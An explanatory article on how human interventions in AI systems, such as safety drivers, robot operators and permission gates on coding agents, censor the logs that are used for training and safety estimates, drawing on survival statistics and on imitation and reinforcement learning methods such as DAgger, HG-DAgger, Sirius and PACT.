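# Censored evidence from AI systems that humans can stop, and its effect on training and safety estimates

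## What is missing when a human can stop the AI

Many AI systems work under a person who can step in. A self-driving test car carries a safety driver, a robot arm has an operator with a joystick, and a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs commands on a computer) asks for permission before it deletes anything. These arrangements often prevent harm, but they also leave gaps in the systems' records. Once a person steps in, nobody sees what the AI would have done next or what would have happened as a result. People mostly step in when something looks wrong, so the missing outcomes are mostly bad ones. Developers still train new models on these records and compute safety figures from them.

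A *gate* is any point where an overseer can veto, stop or replace what the AI system is about to do, and an *intervention* is one use of the gate. The overseer is usually a person but can be a second program. A *gated log* is the record of a system working under a gate, and its contents depend on the form of the gate.

With a veto, the overseer refuses one proposed action and the AI carries on. The log records the proposal, the refusal and whatever the AI tried instead, but not what the refused action would have led to. The rest of the log records an AI that may behave differently because it was refused. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging changes to AI agents from the logs a company already has, treats gates that can refuse an action as a hard case, because if past runs contain no refusals, they can't show how the AI behaves after one.

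A stop ends the task, so someone has to decide how to count a stopped task. Zhao and colleagues want the organisation that runs the agent to declare this beforehand. In their own tests, they count a stopped task as a failure, include any harm already done and assume no further harm. The log therefore has to show when harm occurred, because a single yes or no for each task doesn't show whether a stop at step two would have come before or after the harm. On 300 runs of an agent in an isolated command line, the lowest upper limit on harm that they could certify for a stopping gate was 6.4% with step-by-step harm records and 15.9% without them.

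When a person takes over from the AI and finishes the task, the log is easy to misread because the outcome it records is partly the person's work. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe an automatic version of this, in which a car's safety monitor either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They point out that a safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show that the braking was necessary. To find out, an analyst has to use the data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had kept going.

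### Blank outcomes and absent cases

A hypothetical agent receives 10,000 tasks and, left alone, would cause harm in 200 of them. An overseer reads its plan for each task before the work starts and stops 400 tasks, of which 160 would have ended in harm and 240 would have gone fine. The interventions themselves cause no harm. The remaining 9,600 tasks run, and 40 of them end in harm.

This overseer is decent and catches four in five of the dangerous tasks. But nobody at the company knows that 200 tasks were dangerous. The log contains 9,600 finished tasks, 40 of them harmful, and 400 stopped tasks.

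Statisticians distinguish several kinds of missing outcome. In *censoring*, a case is followed up to some moment, and what would have happened later is unknown. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* (Shadi, Mirshekali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from energy networks. Sensors flag a part and the operator replaces it before it breaks, so the record shows that the part lasted at least that long but not how much longer it would have lasted. When an overseer stops an AI agent halfway through a task, the record is censored in the same way.

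*Truncation* means that the case is absent from the record. Shadi and colleagues mention a fleet of power transformers that engineers have monitored since 1980. Units that failed before 1980 are not in the data, so the old transformers look sturdier than they were. A gated log becomes truncated when somebody removes the stopped runs before the analysis. In the example, this would leave 9,600 rows and no sign of the other 400.

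*Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. The other cases are described in the record, but their outcomes are blank, as with the 400 stopped tasks. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses pretrial systems in which a risk score predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. Outcomes are missing there too, because a defendant whom the judge keeps in jail has no chance to miss the date. If the overseer in the example had stopped the tasks midway, the correct term would be censoring, but the arithmetic would be much the same.

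### Four harm rates for one agent

The question of how often an agent causes harm has at least four answers. Drug trials faced the same difficulty earlier. When a diabetes patient's blood sugar stays too high on the trial drug, doctors cannot ethically withhold an additional drug, called rescue medication. The measurement at the end of the trial then reflects both drugs. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019), one of the common guidelines that the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes for drug regulators and companies, names the possible ways of dealing with such an event, and four of them match the four answers about the agent.

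| Quantity | In the example | Rate | ICH's name for the parallel strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI together | 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | treatment policy |
| The AI's record up to an intervention | 40 of 9,600 | 0.42% | while on treatment |
| Failure or intervention, combined | 440 of 10,000 | 4.4% | composite variable |
| Unsupervised performance | 200 of 10,000 | 2% | hypothetical |

The first rate is the one that matters to the people the system affects, as long as the overseer remains on duty. The second covers only what the AI did while it was in charge, which here means leaving out the stopped tasks, because this overseer acts before the work starts. Leaving them out does little to correct for the overseer's help. It barely changes the figure, because it removes the 160 dangerous tasks along with the 240 harmless ones. The combined rate counts every intervention as a failure of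 the AI, as a trial might count every patient who quits because of side effects as a treatment failure. In this example, the combined rate is more than double the true rate.

*Unsupervised performance* is how well the system would perform on the same cases if nobody intervened. A company needs this number if it plans to remove the overseer or wants to know what happens when the overseer isn't watching. It is the only one of the four that nobody can compute from the log.

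Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour, has terms for this difference. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the *value* of a situation under a policy is the total reward expected from there on if that policy stays in control. If a harm has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the agent's own policy has a value of −0.02 per task. The log comes from a different policy, which combines the agent's policy with the overseer's decisions and has a value of −0.004. A learner that mistakes the second value for the first will treat situations as safe that were safe only because someone intervened.

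Whether data are missing depends on the question, which is why ICH distinguishes events such as rescue medication from missing data. The log is complete for the joint rate of 0.4%, because the outcome of a stopped task is that it did no harm. If the question is about the AI alone, the same 400 rows have missing outcomes. Slides from EFSPI (2025), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, suggest that a trial of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin raised the same issue. The sponsor excluded all data from after the start of rescue medication, and a reviewer at the US drug regulator added an analysis that used patients' outcomes regardless of rescue. The two analyses estimated different things, and neither contained an arithmetical mistake.

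The addendum also asks anyone who uses a hypothetical to spell it out. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient does not need it. Similarly, "if nobody intervenes" could mean that no overseer is present or that the AI never gives cause for concern. Unsupervised performance refers to the first case, and an estimate based on the second would be much too high.

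Another warning in the guideline also applies to comparisons between AI systems. Patients who get through a trial without a given event on one drug often differ from those who do so on the other, so comparing the two groups confuses the effects of the drugs with differences between the patients. Rates computed after deleting stopped tasks have the same problem. A reckless agent whose dangerous plans are all blatant will have nearly all of them deleted, so it can have a lower rate than a careful agent whose rare mistakes are hard to spot.

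### Why a good overseer leaves a bad sample

Deleting the stopped tasks biases the estimate because the overseer is better than chance at stopping tasks that would have ended in harm. If the overseer had picked the 400 tasks at random, the other 9,600 would have been a fair sample, about 192 of them would have ended in harm, and deleting the stopped tasks would have given the correct rate of 2%.

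*Informative censoring* is censoring that is more likely when the unseen outcome would have been bad, even after allowing for what was recorded. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, describe a patient whose failing health makes them more likely both to drop out of a study and to die soon. If nobody recorded the decline, the study loses its sickest members and has no record of why. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, gives an engineering example that is closer to an AI overseer, in which a maintenance crew uses what it knows about a machine's state to service it before it breaks. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, write that only "a poor engineer" would do preventive maintenance "independently of the component lifetime".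 Similarly, an overseer whose interventions were unrelated to danger would not bias the data, but would be useless as a safeguard.

The dependence between stopping and harm is strong in the example, where 40% of the stopped tasks would have ended in harm, compared with 0.42% of those that ran, a ratio of 96.

The clause about "what was recorded" matters because the right records can make it possible to correct the estimate. Suppose all 200 dangerous tasks are among 500 that touch a customer database, and the log marks these 500. The overseer stops every database task while on shift, stops nothing else, and is on shift for four in five of the database tasks. The totals are as before, with 400 stops, of which 160 were needed. But now 100 database tasks got through because the overseer was off shift, which was unrelated to their danger, and 40 of them ended in harm. Applying that 40% rate to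 all 500 gives the correct total of 200 dangerous tasks. Counting each of the 100 tasks five times gives the same result, and this is the idea behind inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW), a standard correction in medical statistics. If the log did not mark database tasks, this correction would be impossible, even with the same tasks and the same stops.

Weighting also fails if the overseer never goes off shift, because all 500 database tasks would then be stopped and there would be no outcomes to count five times. *Positivity*, or support, is the condition that every relevant kind of case or action has some chance of passing the gate, which rules this out. Positivity is most likely to fail where it matters most, because the actions an overseer always blocks are the ones that look worst.

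Zhao and colleagues draw on a condition of this kind, which they call baseline support. If an agent has run under a loose gate, an analyst can replay its log and work out fairly directly what a stricter stopping gate would have done, since the stricter gate only cuts episodes short. The replay assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not know about the new gate. It does not work for judging a looser gate, or no gate at all, from the log of a stricter one, because the analyst would need to know what would have happened after the old stops.

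### What more of the same log cannot settle

Can we tell from the log whether the censoring is informative? If the interventions were unrelated to danger, the simple estimate would be safe to use.

Let T be the time at which the AI would cause harm if nobody intervened, and C the time at which the overseer would intervene if no harm came first. The log records only the earlier time and which event occurred. Statisticians call this a *competing risks* problem, and the classic examples are causes of death. Somebody who dies of heart disease cannot die of cancer later, so a fall in heart deaths can increase cancer deaths. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* treats this as a possible partial explanation for rising cancer mortality. Harm under a gate can likewise rise without any change in the AI. If the overseer in the example gets tired and catches only 100 of the 200 dangerous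 tasks, the joint rate rises from 0.4% to 1%.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that data on whichever event comes first cannot reveal whether the two times are dependent. The proof is a construction. Write Q₁(t) for the probability that a task runs past time t and then ends in harm, and Q₂(t) for the probability that it runs past t and then ends in an intervention. Both can be estimated from the log. Among the tasks still running at time t, harms occur at the rate

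r₁(t) = −Q₁′(t) / (Q₁(t) + Q₂(t)),

where Q₁′ is the slope of Q₁, and interventions occur at a rate r₂(t) with the same formula and Q₂′ on top. Now invent two alarm clocks that know nothing of each other, one going off at rate r₁ and the other at rate r₂. Whichever rings first reproduces Q₁ and Q₂ exactly. So every log that dependent times can produce, independent times can produce too.

In such a double of the 10,000 tasks, the agent is dangerous in only about 42, and the overseer stops 400 at random. Around 9,600 tasks run and 40 end in harm. The log is the same as before, but the true rate of dangerous tasks is 0.42% instead of 2%. If a model that assumes independence fits the log perfectly, that is no evidence of independence, because it would fit perfectly whether or not independence held. Tsiatis made this point against studies that had treated a good fit as encouraging.

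Assuming independence can produce large errors. In Tsiatis's illustration, the true probability of surviving a certain cause of death up to age 10 (in arbitrary units) is 37%. The calculation that assumes independence gives 14% under mild dependence and about 0.2% under stronger dependence. It underestimates survival because the competing cause tends to kill early those who would otherwise have lived longer. When an overseer stops the dangerous tasks, the error is in the opposite direction and makes the AI look safer than it is.

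Background variables can partly solve this problem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds once such variables are included. These conditions cover only two families of models, and an analyst must have grounds for believing that one of them holds.

Without such assumptions, the log still rules some things out. A. V. Peterson worked out in 1976 exactly how much. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, state the bounds in a form that carries over directly:

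P(harm seen by time t) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(harm or intervention by time t).

The left side is the true rate if every intervention was needless, and the right side is the true rate if every intervention prevented a harm. For the 10,000 tasks, the true rate is therefore between 0.4% and 4.4%. Bedford and Meilijson give a smaller example with ten machines. By time 5, three had failed and four had left observation before failing, so the share that would have failed by then is between 30% and 70%. Truncation is worse than censoring because someone who deletes the stopped tasks without recording how many there were can no longer compute the upper bound.

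Willems and colleagues call these the best bounds obtainable from the observed data alone, but say they are generally wide and uninformative. Both ends look implausible for a real overseer, since some interventions are surely needed and some are surely not. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an experiment with language models as supervisors of other models, one supervisor stepped in on 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed. Assuming something between the two ends would narrow the range, but the observed data alone can't justify that assumption.

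In *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, Slud and Rubinstein (1983) narrow Peterson's bounds by assuming limits on how much higher or lower the risk is for cases that have dropped out of view than for those still in it. They used data on 167 men in a prostate-cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating death from a heart attack as the event and death from stroke or embolism as censoring. Peterson's bounds put the share who would have avoided a heart attack for 51 months between 17% and 43%. Assuming that the risks differ by at most a factor of two narrows this to between 26% and 36%.

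A factor of two may be sensible for strokes and heart attacks. For the 10,000 tasks, though, it gives a range of 0.41% to 0.43% for the true harm rate, which excludes the truth by a wide margin because the actual factor was 96. An overseer tries to make this ratio as large as possible, so a seemingly cautious habit from medical statistics can be reckless here. Lindqvist, following Bedford and Meilijson, also warns that when machines fail at a constant rate and a crew withdraws them at a constant rate, assuming independence gives the most optimistic failure rate compatible with the data.

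Collecting more data does not narrow the range. If the agent runs for 10 million tasks under the same overseer, the log will contain about 40,000 harms and 400,000 stops, and the bounds will still be 0.4% and 4.4%. The random error around each bound shrinks, but the gap between them is the share of tasks that the overseer stopped, and that share stays the same. Tsiatis's result already assumes that the analyst knows Q₁ and Q₂ precisely, as if from unlimited data. The gap is small only when interventions are rare. When Komiyama and Matsuda compared prediction models on three real data sets without assuming independent censoring, the usual ranking of the models held only on the mortgage prepayment data, which had little censoring.

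The overseer can recover some of the missing evidence by letting a random sample of flagged tasks go ahead. If 40 of the 400 went ahead, about 16 would end in harm, and the company would learn that roughly 40% of its stops are needed. In a sandbox, the same test would cause no real harm and use only computing time. Zhao and colleagues had a log of 7,200 agent runs without a gate and wanted to estimate the harm rate under a gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try again. For one such gate, they could tell from the log alone only that the rate was between 10.0% and 45.1%. They then restored the sandbox to the moment before each refusal, ran only the continuations, and got an estimate of 15.8%. The rate in live runs with the gate was 16.5%.

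## Robots that imitate the operator who takes over

In imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying what a person does in each situation. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, an expert performs the task and the developers train a policy to predict the expert's action from the robot's camera images and other readings. Experts make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that lets the learner make mistakes and asks the expert what to do in the situations that result. Basic DAgger has no gate, so it shows what a robot can learn from a record without gaps.

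### Labelling every state the learner visits

DAgger works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task with that policy, mistakes included.
3. For every state the learner visited, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole pool.
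5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A policy cloned from a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and the policy did not learn to recover from them. With DAgger and about 1,000 labelled images per round, the learned policy no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one. The scores in both games are for the learned policy playing without the expert.

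The mathematics explains the difference. Let T be the number of steps in the task, with a cost of at most 1 per step. Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. The chance of a first mistake somewhere along the way is at most Tε. After that, the learner may be in states that no recording covers and may do everything wrong for up to T steps. Its expected extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

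T × Tε = T²ε.

Ross and colleagues note that this bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the cost really does grow this fast.

For DAgger, ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. Imagine that the learner starts the task and the expert takes over after some step and finishes it. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's, which happens with an average probability of ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. It takes T such moves to get from an expert who does the whole task to a learner who does the whole task, so the extra cost is at most

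uTε.

For a task of 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the cloning bound is 10. With u = 2, the other bound is 0.2. Doubling the task's length raises the first bound to 40 and the second to 0.4.

The linear bound depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to recover from the learner's errors within a few steps. If one wrong action can ruin the task, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The training method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, and the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. Some policy of the kind being trained must be able to imitate the expert well across all the states collected, or ε will stay large. The expert must also label every state.

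### Keeping only the takeovers

People find this labeling hard. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a robot arm working for 30 seconds at 20 actions a second would leave a person with 600 states to label. On a real car, DAgger also has a half-trained policy drive while the expert turns a steering wheel that may have no effect.

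Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the expert decide when to take over (HG stands for "human-gated"). The learner drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then has sole control, drives back to safety and returns the wheel. If x is the full situation, o is what the robot observes of it, and g(x) is 1 when the expert considers x unsafe and 0 otherwise, the action carried out is

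g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o),

where π_H is the human's policy and π_N the learner's. Apart from some initial demonstrations, the training data consist only of the steps with g(x) = 1.

Recording the expert's actions only during takeovers loses much of what made DAgger work. While the learner is in control, nobody records what the expert would have done, so errors the expert tolerates go uncorrected. When the expert takes over, the learner's error is interrupted, and there is no record of where it would have led. The linear bound depends on the learner's error rate across all the states it would visit alone, but the takeover data only measure that rate in states where a human was driving. The measured rate can be far too low, because the human never lets the robot reach the worst states.

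Kelly and colleagues tested their method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The trained policies drove without takeovers, with a safety driver on board. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and six road departures. Judging by the reported rates, each policy drove only about a kilometre. Zero collisions in one kilometre is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost three per kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing.

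Mandlekar and colleagues object to throwing away the robot's own actions. Without them, they argue, the next policy may behave quite differently from the current one and make new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps both kinds of data but gives the takeovers more weight. If D_I is the set of steps taken by the operator and D_R the set taken by the robot, each robot step has a weight of 1 and each operator step has a weight of

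α = |D_R| / |D_I|.

With 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 operator steps, each operator step counts nine times, so the two sets have equal influence.

They compared methods on two tasks for a simulated arm: threading a rod through a ring, with one operator, and loading a coffee machine, with three. The success rates are for the trained policies running without an operator.

| Training data | Threading | Coffee machine |
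|---|---|---|
| 30 initial demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers and robot steps, unweighted | 74.7% | not tested |
| Takeovers and robot steps, weighted | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The weighted method might have scored higher because better policies had collected better data for it. To check, Mandlekar and colleagues trained it on the final dataset that HG-DAgger had collected. It still reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee, so most of the gain came from how the method used the data.

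### The seconds before a takeover

Training a robot to copy its own actions can teach it the mistakes that made the operator step in. Suppose a robot takes 10 actions a second and the operator reacts one second late. The log then contains 10 bad actions that the operator did not override, and a training program will treat them as accepted.

In a one-minute run with three takeovers of four seconds each, the operator takes 120 of the 600 actions and the robot takes 480. Thirty of the robot's actions are bad, which is about 6% of its actions and, after weighting, only 3% of the total. But these 30 actions are concentrated where the robot needs help. When a gripper has begun to drift away from a slot, the log may contain only examples of drifting further, because the operator's corrections start a second later and from a different position. Collecting more runs does not solve this, because every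 takeover adds another ten bad actions.

The delay can be longer than a second. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, observed an average of two seconds, or about 15 robot actions. Their system, Sirius, therefore sorts the log into four classes: full demonstrations, takeovers, ordinary robot actions, and the 15 robot actions before each takeover. Each step in class c has the weight

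w(c) = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the class in the log and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for takeovers and zero for the actions just before them. Demonstrations keep their share, and ordinary robot actions get the rest. If a log contains 20% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% pre-takeover actions and 65% ordinary robot actions, the weights are 1, 5, 0 and about 0.46.

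Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut and hanging a tool, and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Without the operator, the policies beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. Performance in simulation fell when the actions before a takeover counted as ordinary robot actions. The real-robot comparison used 32 trials of one trained policy per method.

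Each task also had only one operator, and the cut-off of 15 actions suits that person's reaction time. An operator who took three seconds to react would leave about seven bad actions in the data, and a faster operator's data would lose some good actions.

The operator rescued every run that was going wrong, so the Sirius log also lacks failed runs, and reweighting cannot supply them. Liu and colleagues tried a reinforcement learning method on this data, but it did poorly. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the value of actions from such a log.

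### Treating silence as approval

Giving the pre-takeover actions a weight of zero also throws away the information that they were bad. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, and in the longer *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), use that information. They assume that the operator has a region of "good enough" behaviour in mind, leaves the robot alone while it stays inside, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The learner gives every action a in every state s a score Q(s, a), where lower is better, and picks the action with the lowest score. The log then puts three kinds of constraint on the scores:

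- Q(s, a) ≤ B for robot actions that the operator let pass;
- Q(s, a) > B for the last part of the robot's drive before a takeover;
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the operator's action a during a takeover and every alternative a′.

B is a fixed threshold, and training penalises scores that violate a constraint. On real and simulated driving tasks, the method learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute, though this figure measures human effort rather than success rate.

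This approach avoids the problem of missing outcomes by training the robot to do the task well enough that nobody interrupts, rather than as well as possible. A run can then end at the takeover, because what would have happened next doesn't matter. Like the combined rate of failures and interventions, the approach counts needless takeovers against the robot, and it also accepts any mistake the operator missed. The operator's corrections aren't always right either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections.

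*ReIL* (Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita, 2022) also ends the run at the takeover, but adds a critic, the part of a reinforcement learner that estimates the future reward of an action. A takeover gets a lower reward than any the task itself could give, and rewards after the takeover do not count. Otherwise, the operator's good driving would raise the estimated value of the mistake that caused the takeover.

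Parnichkun and colleagues compared ReIL with HG-DAgger while a supervisor stood ready to help. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with a program as supervisor, both methods succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and needed similar amounts of help. On a small wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles indoors, ReIL needed 0.27 supervised steps per episode and HG-DAgger needed 1.00 after training on the same data, in episodes of about 36 steps. HG-DAgger's path also wobbled more as corrections accumulated. The researchers explain that HG-DAgger learns to recover from bad positions but not to avoid them, as one would expect from a log that contains only recoveries. Because the supervisor could step in, these figures don't show how often the robot would have hit something on its own with either method.

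These older scores are out of date as measures of what robots can do. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, each within 15 minutes. One task was to follow a person, and the other was to move forward without collisions using raw camera and depth images.

During a takeover, their system records both the human's action and the action the robot would have chosen. Training raises the value assigned to the human's action and lowers the value assigned to the robot's. The log therefore includes the robot's rejected choices, which HG-DAgger loses, but still lacks their consequences. In a driving simulation, policies trained this way needed less help during training than those trained with Spencer and colleagues' method, and completed more trips when tested without the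 expert.

### Gates with a known rule

Correcting for takeovers by weighting requires knowing how likely a takeover was in each state. This is easy with DAgger's optional gate, which at each step has the robot carry out the expert's action with probability β and its own otherwise. These takeovers are unrelated to danger, and the robot keeps control for k steps in a row with probability (1 − β)^k. An analyst could weight the surviving stretches by the inverse of that probability. With β = 0.5, however, only one in 1,024 ten-step stretches survives on average, so the estimate would depend on very few cases.

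Other gates follow a fixed rule. In the older method SafeDAgger, a trained classifier predicts whether the robot's action would be far from the operator's. If so, the robot hands control to the operator, then takes it back when the prediction changes. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps this trigger but leaves the operator in control until the robot's proposed action is close to the operator's actual action. In three simulated movement tasks, this reduced handovers by 46% to 79%, and the resulting policies matched or beat those of the other methods when tested without interventions. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases its gate on how new and how risky a situation is, and keeps the number of interventions within a budget.

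With such a rule, an analyst can compute whether the robot would have called for help in any logged state, if the log includes the classifier version and thresholds in use. But positivity still fails unless the developers make the robot skip a few calls at random, because otherwise it never continues alone from a state that triggers a call.

When a person decides whether to take over, the chance of a takeover has to be estimated. *MILE* (2025) trains a model of when and how people intervene. In a study on a real robot, people intervened about 30–40% of the time, and the model predicted their takeovers better than always guessing "no intervention" and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. In Kelly and colleagues' formula, however, the person's decision to take over depends on the full situation x, while the robot's data contain only the observation o. A model trained on those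 data therefore cannot account for a takeover prompted by a sound if the robot has no microphone.

### Scores with the operator in the room

Unlike most people who work with gated logs, robot researchers can run the robot without an operator and let it fail. Many of the success rates above come from such tests, so they measure unsupervised performance directly, even though the gate damaged the training data.

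Scores for the human and robot together can look very different from the robot's scores alone. With its operator, Sirius completed 100% of its tasks in every round, whether its policy was good or bad. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) therefore assess autonomy (how far a robot depends on human help) separately from robustness and safety. They also warn that fewer interventions are not always better, because withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe.

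An experiment by Hoque and colleagues shows how much a policy's success can depend on the operator's help. A real robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The researchers trained one policy on 20 demonstrations and then stopped training, so that only the gate, which calls the operator, varied. Alone, the policy succeeded in 0 of 10 trials. It succeeded in 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's gate and 8 of 10 with LazyDAgger's. In the LazyDAgger trials, the operator performed 43 of the 90 actions.

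## Robots that learn by reinforcement while humans rescue them

A robot that only copies its operator rarely becomes better than the operator. In reinforcement learning, the robot also tries actions of its own and learns from a reward which ones work, so it can find faster or more precise ways to do a task. But a real robot that starts with random attempts seldom succeeds and may break something, so developers let a person take over during training. HIL-SERL, a system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, works like this:

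1. An operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The developers train a classifier to recognise a finished task, which gives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 at every other step.
2. The robot acts with its current policy. The operator watches, takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary, and hands control back.
3. The system saves every step as a transition, which consists of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. The robot's steps and the operator's go into the same online store.
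4. A second program trains the critic and the policy, taking half of each batch from the online store and half from a separate store of demonstrations. It regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

According to Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, a later system built on HIL-SERL, the operator's corrections go into both stores.

After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, Luo and colleagues' robots had near-perfect success rates on tasks such as fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation learning with the same amount of human data. So the problem described next doesn't prevent learning, but it can slow it and make the result worse.

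### How a rescue raises the value of a mistake

The critic's estimate Q(s, a) is the future reward it expects after action a in situation s. Here, higher is better, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. For each stored transition, the *Bellman update* moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation and π(s′) is the action the robot's policy would choose there. The value of an action thus depends on the value of the next one. Over many updates, the reward for finishing the task spreads back to the steps that came before it.

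Suppose a robot knocks a part out of line and, without help, would fail and earn 0. The operator takes over and straightens the part, and the task succeeds 50 steps after the mistake, earning a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, at the time of the mistake. If the reward spreads back through the whole run, the critic will value the mistake at about 0.61 instead of 0.

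If a good action in the same situation would have finished the task in 30 steps, its value is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The critic still rates the good action higher, but only by 0.13 when the difference should be 0.74, because it scores the failure as a delay of 20 steps.

The formula uses the value of the robot's own next action, not the operator's, so it doesn't require this error. But the robot's action at the moment of the takeover never ran, so the log has no transition showing where it would have led. The critic, a neural network, fills such gaps by generalising from similar cases, and the action recorded in that situation is the operator's, which led to success. More training on the same log doesn't help, because the robot's continuation is still missing. A value of 0.61 would be correct for a robot that had learned to rescue itself, so the error matters most early in training, when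 the robot can't do this yet and the operator steps in often.

### Taking back the credit

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, keep HIL-SERL's training loop but lower the targets for the steps that led to a takeover. To find those steps, their method, PACT, uses a small model trained on 20 demonstrations. The model estimates how much of the task is done, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the camera images and the arm's position. If the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, PACT marks the start of a bad stretch, t_a. The stretch ends at t_r, when the estimate has begun to rise steadily again or, if it doesn't, just before the takeover.

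PACT then compares two actions in the situation s_h where the operator took over: the operator's action a_H and the action a_R that the robot's policy would have taken. The takeover implies that a_H is better. If the critic ranks a_R higher, PACT uses the difference as a measure of the critic's error:

A = max(Q(s_h, a_R) − Q(s_h, a_H), 0).

For each step t in the bad stretch, the target becomes

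r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) − ω(t) A, with ω(t) = exp(−3 (t_r − t) / (t_r − t_a)).

The weight ω(t) rises from about 0.05 to 1 over the stretch, because the later actions are more clearly to blame. If the critic gives the robot's action 0.65 and the operator's 0.50, A is 0.15. A target of 0.61 for the last bad step then falls to 0.46. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the operator's action and away from the robot's.

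The researchers compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five real tasks. Human control is the share of training steps in which the operator controlled the robot.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Human control, HIL-SERL | Human control, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 85.0% | 95.0% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Insertion | 73.0% | 90.0% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| Pick | 67.0% | 95.0% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Pick and place | 55.0% | 70.0% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
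| Assembly | 10.0% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

Average training time also fell, from 81 to 63 minutes. On the insertion task, PACT reached 90% success after 30 minutes. It reached only 60% without the change to the critic and 80% without the extra policy training, which suggests that most of the gain on this task came from correcting the values.

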